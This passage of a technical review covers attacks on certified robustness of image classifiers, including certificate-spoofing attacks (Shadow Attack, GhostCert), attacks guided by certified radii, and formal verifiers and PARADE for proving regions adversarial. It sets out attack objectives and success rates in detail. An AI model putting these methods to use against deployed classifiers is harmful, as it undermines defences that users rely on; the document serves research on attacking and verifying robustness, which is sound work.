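On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger average radii than the correct ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues describe their results as if the wrong labels had larger radii throughout. To limit computation, they tried only 10 of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet picture, so a full search might have found larger radii.

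Training the smoothed classifier on adversarial images did not prevent the attack. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this training raised the mean radius of natural images to 0.60, but the attack images still averaged 0.65.

Spoofing also works against certificates that involve no sampling. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method based on interval bounds, whose certificates covered changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. The nine smaller networks correctly labelled and certified an average of 27.9% of natural images, but gave a wrong label and a certificate to 33.1% of the attack images. For changes of up to 2/255, the paper reports the rate for attack images as 46.1% in its results table but roughly 15% in its text, and does not explain the difference.

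### GhostCert

In GhostCert, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, restored a norm limit and showed that a spoofed certificate does not need such a large perturbation. They replaced the three penalties with a mask that selects the parts of the image where changes are allowed. The attack maximises the average of

L( x + η + m · δ, true label ), subject to ‖m · δ‖ ≤ ε

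over random noise draws η. Here m is 1 inside the selected regions and 0 elsewhere. The method chooses regions that follow the outlines of objects and that strongly influence the classifier's decision. Perturbations confined to whole objects should look more natural than patches with arbitrary edges. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and lowers its loss instead.

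Vo and colleagues show two ImageNet examples side by side with Shadow Attack.

| Radius of the original | Shadow Attack, size | Shadow Attack, false radius | GhostCert, size | GhostCert, false radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 13.28 | 1.14 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 0.58 | 12.94 | 1.23 | 6 | 1.23 |

A perturbation with a norm of 4 changes pixel values by an average of about 2.6 levels out of 255 if spread over the whole picture, though GhostCert concentrates the change in selected regions. The non-overlap rule would allow a perturbation as small as 1.63 in the first example, so GhostCert's perturbation may not be the smallest possible. The repeated value of 1.23 is the largest radius that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.5. If Vo and colleagues used that noise level for these examples, the classifier gave all 1,000 copies the same wrong label.

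The tests used 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each combination of defence and noise level, with limits on the perturbation norm from 2 to 10. Against an ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly 100% of images, while Shadow Attack levelled off at around 40%. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and Shadow Attack on just over 20%. Against DensePure, a smoothed classifier preceded by a diffusion denoiser, the untargeted success rate at σ = 0.25 rose from 30% to 100% as the norm limit increased.

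The untargeted rates probably overstate how often GhostCert produced a false certificate. The extended version of *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2025) counts an attack as successful whenever the system does not certify the image with its original label, even if the classifier abstains. Raising the loss on the true label does not ensure that the noisy copies all receive the same wrong label, and the classifier can abstain when votes are split among several labels. The targeted rates are stricter because they count only images certified with the chosen label.

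Small perturbations often caused abstention. In targeted attacks on a single network at σ = 0.5, the classifier abstained on 84% of images with a perturbation limit of 2 and on 45% with a limit of 10. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) argues that an attacker who can trigger abstention at will can effectively disable a system. The paper demonstrates this with backdoors planted during training, and recommends a fallback, such as human review, that can handle the system's full load.

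The mask seems to matter mainly for targeted attacks. In a test on 20 images with a limit of 10, GhostCert and a version that altered a random half of the pixels each succeeded on 18 images in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks, GhostCert succeeded on six images and the random version on one. For untargeted attacks, much of GhostCert's improvement over Shadow Attack may therefore come from optimising under a norm limit without the three penalties.

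Vo and colleagues also asked people which of two altered images looked more natural. Participants chose GhostCert's image over Shadow Attack's 74% of the time at a limit of 2 and 58% to 69% of the time at higher limits. This comparison does not show whether people would notice that GhostCert's images had been changed from the originals.

### Whether the spoofed certificates are false

Both groups accept that their attacks do not disprove any certificate. If an altered image has a "gibbon" certificate with radius 1.23, the classifier is guaranteed to label every image less than 1.23 away from it "gibbon" too. Any image that the classifier labels "panda" must therefore be at least 1.23 away from the altered image. In GhostCert's first example, the change had a norm of 4, which is consistent with the certificate.

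The guarantee has practical value if the attacker's changes are limited in size. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) considers a system that accepts an image only if it can certify the label to a radius ε. If the attacker changed the image by no more than ε, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have given it the same label. That label may still be wrong, because the classifier may have mislabelled the original.

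Critics object that attackers need not respect the limit and that users may not know it exists. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that a radius measures only the distance to a change of label, which could be from a clean image to an adversarial one, from an adversarial image back to the correct label, or from one wrong label to another. The paper concludes that a certificate does not help distinguish clean images from attacked ones.

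Ghiasi and colleagues' results support the practical warning. On CIFAR-10, a user who trusted labels with larger radii would have trusted the attack images more than the natural ones. On ImageNet at the higher noise levels, the same rule would have favoured natural images, so the radius was of some use in detecting that attack. But a user could not rely on it, because GhostCert often produced false radii close to or above those of the original images.

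The paper's conclusion is too strong when the attacker's changes have a known size limit. If a sensor or file check prevented changes larger than 0.5, a certificate with radius 0.5 would prove that the attack had not altered the classifier's answer. But people can overlook much larger changes, such as the panda perturbation.

*Position* also rejects the idea that the radius measures how much effort an attack would take, because attackers can use certificates as guides. This depends on whether effort means computing time or perturbation size. The Certification Aware Attack took less computing time than PGD, so a certificate can make the search easier. But no attack can change the label with a perturbation smaller than a true certified radius.

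Certificates are easier to interpret when the defender knows the correct labels. Mangal and colleagues prove that a classifier's accuracy under any attack limited to ε is at least the share of test images it both labels correctly and certifies to radius ε, apart from the error in estimating that share from a finite test set. The proof assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that small changes do not alter an image's true label. The guarantee applies to overall accuracy, so a user who sees one label and one radius cannot tell whether that label is correct.

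All of these arguments assume that the software computes the radius correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes two programming errors and a floating-point problem in an earlier certifier. One error could make it certify fragile networks as robust. In a test of that error, the paper produced adversarial images within a distance of 1.58 for 8,682 test images that had been certified to that distance. Those certificates were false, unlike the ones that Shadow Attack and GhostCert obtain, which are true but misleading.

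### Keeping the certificate secret

Cullen and colleagues argue that defenders should treat certificates as confidential. They recommend releasing only the label, because anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level σ can calculate the radius.

Keeping σ secret while releasing the vote shares offers limited protection. Cullen and colleagues found that their attack could still reduce the perturbation size in some conditions when the attacker overestimated σ by 50%. The certified radius is proportional to σ, so this attacker overestimates the radius and takes steps that are too long. The input can still be misclassified after such a step because the true decision boundary is often well outside the certified ball.

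The experiments do not measure how much keeping certificates secret would help. In the main tests, the attacker knew σ and could compute gradients through the smoothed network, which is enough access to compute the certificates itself. Secrecy could matter only against attackers with less access, and Cullen and colleagues leave testing this to future work. They expect that a determined attacker could train a substitute network and attack that instead, though this would take more work.

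Attackers can also calculate radii for systems that never issue certificates. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, attacked networks that label every pixel of a picture, for example as road or pedestrian. Their attack adds noise to the picture, averages the network's confidence scores and estimates a certified radius for each pixel. It then multiplies each pixel's loss by

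1 / ( 1 + exp( a · radius + b ) )

With a = 2 and b = −4, a pixel with a radius of 0 has a weight of 0.98, and one with a radius of 4 has a weight of 0.02. The attack therefore focuses on the pixels that seem easiest to change. Qu and colleagues report that the weighting improved on PGD by up to 50% in reducing pixel accuracy. Their radii are not valid certificates, because they are computed from plain averages with no margin for sampling error, but the attack uses them only to rank the pixels.

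If the defender releases only labels, an attacker cannot read these scores directly but can still use an attack such as Hong and colleagues' certifiable attack, which needs only labels. That attack requires many queries for each estimate, so hiding the scores and radii may still make an attack slower or easier to detect.

A defender can use certificates internally without showing them to users. Mangal and colleagues suggest rejecting images that the system cannot certify or sending them to a person for review. Even then, an attacker who can see which images the system rejects learns whether each image's certified radius is above the required minimum. The attacker could test a series of altered images to find where the system stops certifying them, then use that point to guide the search for an adversarial image.

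## Deterministic proofs that every transformation succeeds, and how they compare

Testing a random sample of rotations can show that an attack usually works, but it cannot rule out a narrow range of angles at which the attack fails. A deterministic proof covers every angle in a given range, including untested ones.

These proofs rely on bound propagation because testing a network on infinitely many angles is impossible. The method starts with limits on the inputs, then works through the network layer by layer, computing limits that hold for every input in the range.

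### Intervals and linear bounds on two neurons

An invented network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the method. The inputs x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1. Each neuron outputs a sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The wrong label "gibbon" leads the correct label "panda" by

lead = 3.5 − a − b

The attacker wants to prove that this lead is positive for all inputs. The simplest way is to give every quantity a lowest and a highest value. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so a and b each lie between 0 and 2. The lead is therefore at least 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that it is positive. The lead actually never falls below 1.5. The bound is too low because the intervals allow a and b to equal 2 at the same time, which is impossible since a = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and b = 2 requires x₂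 = −1.

DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, keeps track of such connections by using linear functions as limits. If the sum z entering a neuron ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the output never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

max(0, z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is z/2 + 1. Replacing a and b with their lines gives

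lead ≥ 3.5 − [ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 ] − [ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ] = 1.5 − x₁

The two x₂ terms cancel, and since x₁ is at most 1, the lead is at least 0.5. The proof succeeds, although the limit is still 1 below the true minimum.

DeepPoly also bounds each neuron's output from below with a line, either zero or z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. If z cannot change sign within the input range, the neuron needs no approximation. In a deeper network, DeepPoly substitutes the lines of each layer into those of the next until only the inputs remain. Every approximation can loosen the result, so large networks are harder to verify.

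Splitting the input range often makes a failed proof succeed. If the constant in the example were 2.8 instead of 3.5, the linear limit would be −0.2 and the proof would fail. Treating negative and positive values of x₁ separately allows closer-fitting lines in each half, and the lower of the two limits is then 0.13. Splitting wherever the limits are inconclusive is called branch and bound.

### Enclosing every rotated image

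A range of rotation angles produces a set of images to verify. As the angle changes, each pixel takes its value from different neighbouring pixels in the original image, so its value follows an irregular curve. Bounding each pixel by its lowest and highest values over the range would enclose all the rotated images, but also many images that no rotation could produce, such as those in which one pixel has its value at 0 degrees and the next has its value at 10 degrees.

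DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines that depend on the angle θ:

A · θ + B ≤ pixel value ≤ A′ · θ + B′

All the pixels share the same θ, so the enclosure excludes many of the impossible combinations of pixel values. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepG finds the lower line for a pixel.

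1. Rotate the image to a number of sampled angles. Find the line that lies on or below all the sampled values and is closest to them on average.
2. Compute a limit L on how fast the distance between the pixel's value and this line can change with the angle.
3. Measure the distance at many points in the range, and lower the line by enough to cover the angles in between.

The third step is a proof because of the limit L. If the software divides a range of width w into N equal parts and measures the distance at the middle of each, every angle is within w/(2N) of a measured one. The distance at any angle is therefore at most L · w/(2N) smaller than at the nearest measured angle. With a range of 6 degrees, 100 parts and a limit of 0.1 per degree, this allowance is 0.003. The upper line works the same way. For scaling, the scale factor replaces the angle. Shifts have two parameters, so they need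 planes instead of lines.

The lines fit the curve better over a shorter range. Halving the range cuts the gap between the two lines to about a quarter where the curve bends smoothly, but only to half at a sharp corner. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST digits, 98 of which the network classified correctly. For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, they certified 86 digits when they split the range into 6-degree pieces and all 98 with 1-degree pieces.

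Super-DeepG is a version of DeepG that replaces its slower calculations with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. With 1-degree pieces, it took 0.40 seconds per digit, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. On CIFAR-10, both methods certified 65 of 100 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, but DeepG took 40 minutes per image and Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, because DeepG cannot use a graphics card.

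A more elaborate enclosure can also improve the result. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) encloses each pixel with several connected line segments and settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods. With 6-degree pieces, this method certified 91 of the 100 digits, compared with 86 for Super-DeepG, but took 28.3 seconds per digit instead of 1.14. Super-DeepG with 1-degree pieces was faster than this and certified more digits, so using smaller pieces helped more here than using the more elaborate enclosure.

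But splitting cannot make up for very loose bounds. An older method, FGV, approximates each step of a rotation separately, including the sine and cosine. On the same CIFAR-10 test, it certified no more than 23 images, even when it used pieces of two millionths of a degree and took 443 seconds per image. It does much better on networks trained specifically for it, where it roughly matches Super-DeepG.

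### PARADE: proving a whole region adversarial

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues used these verifiers to generate attacks in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020, presented at ICLR 2022). Their method, PARADE, produces a region in which every point makes the network give the same wrong label.

1. Attack an image thousands of times and fit a box around the successful attacks.
2. Ask the verifier for a linear lower limit on the wrong label's lead, and find its lowest value e in the box. If e is zero or more, the proof is complete.
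3. Otherwise, shrink the box until this linear limit is nowhere below c · e, where c is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Return to step 2 with the smaller box.

The two-neuron example with the constant 2.8 shows why the box should shrink gradually. The linear limit is 0.8 − x₁, and its lowest value is −0.2, so cutting the box off at x₁ = 0.8 would complete the proof immediately. With c = 0.65, PARADE first cuts it only to 0.93, where the old limit is −0.13. The lines fit the smaller box more closely, so the new limit is about −0.08. After several more rounds, the proof succeeds with a box that extends to about 0.88 instead of 0.8.

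In this example, the network gives every point in the original box the wrong label. PARADE discards about 6% of the box only because the linear limit is loose, so the region it produces may be smaller than the true adversarial region.

Dimitrov and colleagues first tested small changes to pixel values. They compared PARADE, which can shrink each side of the box by a different amount, with a simpler method that shrinks all sides equally. Each case in the table is one image with one wrong label that ordinary attacks could produce. A method succeeded if it proved a region containing more than 1,000 images. The region sizes are medians.

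| Network | Neurons | Cases | PARADE, successes | Equal shrinking, successes | PARADE, images in region | Equal shrinking, images in region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 53 | 53 | 41 | 10^121 | 10^24 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 32 | 32 | 31 | 10^494 | 10^339 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 29 | 28 | 15 | 10^137 | 10^9 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 44 | 44 | 28 | 10^486 | 10^360 |
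| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 36 | 36 | 26 | 10^573 | 10^380 |

PARADE succeeded in 193 of 194 cases and took about two minutes per region on the largest network. The regions contain many images, but only a tiny fraction of those the attack allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and choosing between two levels for about 1,900 of them gives 10^573 images. The attack's norm limit of 0.008 allows roughly five levels for every value, or about 10^2147 images in total, so random noise within that limit would almost never land in the region.

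In the second set of tests, the attack transformed the image without adding a pattern. PARADE searched for a range of rotations, scalings and other changes that all produce the same wrong label. It used DeepG to enclose the transformed images, and split the starting box in two because DeepG's bounds are loose over wide ranges. Across nine combinations of network and transformations, each with three or four parameters, it succeeded in 356 of 392 cases. Splitting the box more finely, without shrinking it, succeeded in only 33. PARADE's average time per region ranged from 6 to 25 minutes, and the largest CIFAR-10 network in these tests had only 4,852 neurons.

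For one combination on CIFAR-10, the typical region contained more than 10^599 images. That count includes every image inside DeepG's enclosure, many of which no allowed transformation would produce. The width of the parameter range would be a better measure of how useful such an attack is.

Dimitrov and colleagues also used the centres of their pixel regions to attack classifiers protected by randomised smoothing. On average, the wrong labels at these centres had certified radii two to six times as large as those from the individual attacks used to build the regions. This comparison favours PARADE, because they chose the noise level that gave PARADE its largest radii and used it for every method.

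### What an average of 95.5% can hide

The same paper compares PARADE with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an attack's average success. Dimitrov and colleagues adapted EOT to enlarge a box of transformations while keeping the success rate on random draws high, and they accepted a box if at least 90% of the draws in it succeeded. The comparison used rotations, scalings and shears on the MNIST network with 48,064 neurons.

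EOT produced 24 regions with an average success rate of 95.5%, while PARADE proved 44. Dimitrov and colleagues then tested the corner of each EOT region nearest to the unaltered image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. The attack's success rate was below 50% in 14 of the 24 corners, and zero in nine of those 14.

The average did not reveal this because the corner is so small. With three parameters, it fills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the region, so even complete failure there lowers the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. As with any group of transformations this rare, 738 random draws miss the corner about 48% of the time, and it takes 2,995 draws to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. A single failure there would not stand out anyway, because about 4.5% of draws fail across the whole region.

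More parameters make such corners even harder to find. The hardest mixture in the RobustUAP experiments has seven parameters, so a corner covering a tenth of each parameter's range would fill one ten-millionth of the full space. It would take about 30 million draws to have a 95% chance of hitting that corner at least once.

Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that an empirical region can look like a much stronger attack than it is. Their criticism is fair if a reader assumes the 95.5% success rate applies everywhere in the region, but the figure is correct as an average. Their version of EOT also made weak corners likely, because it enlarged each box as long as the average stayed high, which tends to push the edges into transformations that fail. The corner nearest the unaltered image contains the mildest transformations, which are the least likely to change the label. An engineer who suspects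 such a corner can draw 738 transformations from it alone and measure its success rate to within 5 percentage points, so sampling mainly misses failures in places that nobody thought to check.

### Limits on a probability without random draws

A proof can also give limits on the share of transformations that succeed, without showing that all of them do. Suppose that all angles from −10 to 10 degrees are equally likely, and a verifier proves that an attack works from −10 to 6 degrees and fails from 9 to 10. The attack is then proven to work at 80% of angles and to fail at 5%. The remaining 15% is unsettled, so the success rate lies between 80% and 95%. Splitting the unsettled range and running the verifier on each part narrows these limits.

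*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) turned this idea into a general method. The method repeatedly splits the boxes with the highest probability, since settling those improves the limits most. The earlier *PROVEN* also computed such a probability without sampling, but it used a single pair of linear functions for the whole region, so it could not tighten a loose result by splitting.

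On a standard test using aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons, the new method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one. The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of inputs, so treating every pixel as a separate input would usually be impractical. A rotation has only one parameter, so this approach is much more promising for geometric transformations than for pixel noise.

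*BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the neurons instead of the inputs. One branch assumes that the sum entering a chosen neuron is negative, and the other assumes that it is not. Within each branch, that neuron needs no approximation, so the linear limits become tighter. For some input distributions, the method may need random sampling to estimate a branch's probability, which again introduces a chance of sampling error.

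### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Dimitrov and colleagues wrote that verifiers could not yet handle ImageNet networks, and that PARADE would improve as verifiers did. Verifiers have since improved considerably. Researchers compare them in a yearly competition, where each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools.

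*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five sets of image problems.

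| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network on Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Camera movements in indoor scenes | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |

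The number of parameters is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, because some VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, while the far smaller transformers contain operations that are harder to bound. The camera problems cover only movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees, so even 99 successes out of 100 are little evidence of robustness to a visible tilt.

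Results for wider ranges are weaker. On Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network not specially trained for rotations, but they had to split the range into 500 pieces. Randomised smoothing has certified 30.4% of full-size ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, with a small chance of sampling error.

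Networks trained to be easy to verify are less accurate, and many images still lack a proof. The competition's organisers describe a network that classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With 1,000 seconds for each image, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the images against changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. For changes of up to 8/255, a second network had an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A wider network for the 2/255 limit had a higher accuracy than the first, 85.4%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the first, so the wider network may be robust on more images than the verifier could certify.

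A proof has no sampling error, but the software that produces it can be wrong. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, on problems designed to expose such errors, and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, did so 94 times. Some errors may go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. A false proof there would be hard to detect, because the designers of that set had removed most problems with known counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but networks round their calculations, so a proof that holds by a very small margin may not hold when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that other software can check as a long-term goal.

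### Proofs about universal perturbations

To rule out universal perturbations, a defender has to consider many images together. Xu and Singh define worst-case robustness as the highest universal success rate any perturbation within the norm limit can reach. Verifying each image separately can greatly overstate that rate. For example, one image might change its label only when a certain pixel gets brighter, and another only when the same pixel gets darker. Each image is vulnerable on its own, but no single perturbation can change both labels. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) therefore argues that a verifier must account for all the images receiving the same perturbation.

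An attacker who has already built a perturbation faces an easier problem, because only the transformation can vary. DeepG can compute linear bounds on the rotated pattern, and adding an image's pixel values to them gives bounds on every input the network might receive. If a verifier proves that the pattern changes the label at every angle in the range for 700 of 1,000 images, then every rotated copy has a universal success rate of at least 70% on those 1,000 images. The true minimum may be higher, because the other 300 images need not all keep their labels at the same angle. Such a proof would replace the sampling-based guarantee that Xu and Singh give for RobustUAP, but it would take at least 1,000 verifications, each on a network small enough for the verifier.

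### Random conditions and deliberate opponents

The table compares the main approaches. The entries under scale are the largest image sets or networks in the experiments described so far.

| Approach | Claim | Chance of sampling error | Access needed | Cost | Scale | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | The attack works well on average | Not stated | Gradients | One gradient per sampled transformation at every step | ImageNet | Weak cases behind a good average |
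| Sampled success rate | At least a certain share of transformations succeed | Chosen in advance, often 5% | Labels | 738 draws per estimate, and about two hours to build a RobustUAP perturbation | ImageNet | Small groups of failures |
| Randomised smoothing | The majority vote stays the same within a radius | Usually 0.1% | Labels | 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image | ImageNet | Behaviour of the original network |
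| Branch and bound for probabilities | The success rate lies between two limits | None, if the method computes every probability exactly | Weights | 21 seconds on average in the aircraft test | 300 neurons, five inputs | Ranges the verifier has not settled |
| PARADE | Every point of a region succeeds | None | Weights | About 2 to 25 minutes per region | 62,464 neurons | Successful attacks outside the region |

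The choice between a deterministic proof and a probabilistic certificate depends mainly on who or what picks the transformation. If a sticker tilts at random, an average success rate of 95.5% means the attack works 95.5% of the time, even if it always fails in one corner of the region.

A defender who knows about the attack might instead rotate every image to the angle at which the attack is least effective. For nine of the 24 EOT regions, a defender who could choose any transformation in the region could reduce the attack's success to zero. Against such a defender, only the attack's minimum success over the whole region matters, and a proof gives a lower bound on that minimum.

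A proof can be too strict a test when conditions are random. If an attack works at 99.9% of angles, no valid proof can cover the full range, although the attack would almost never fail in practice. An engineer can combine the two methods by using proofs where the verifier can prove success and sampling the remaining angles. Suppose a proof covers 80% of the equally likely angles, and 738 random draws from the other 20% show a success rate of 95%. With a margin of error of 5 percentage points, the true rate in that part is at least 90% with 95% confidence. The overall success rate is then at least 98% with the same confidence. Because the sampling covers a fifth of the range, its 5-point margin adds only one point of uncertainty to the total.
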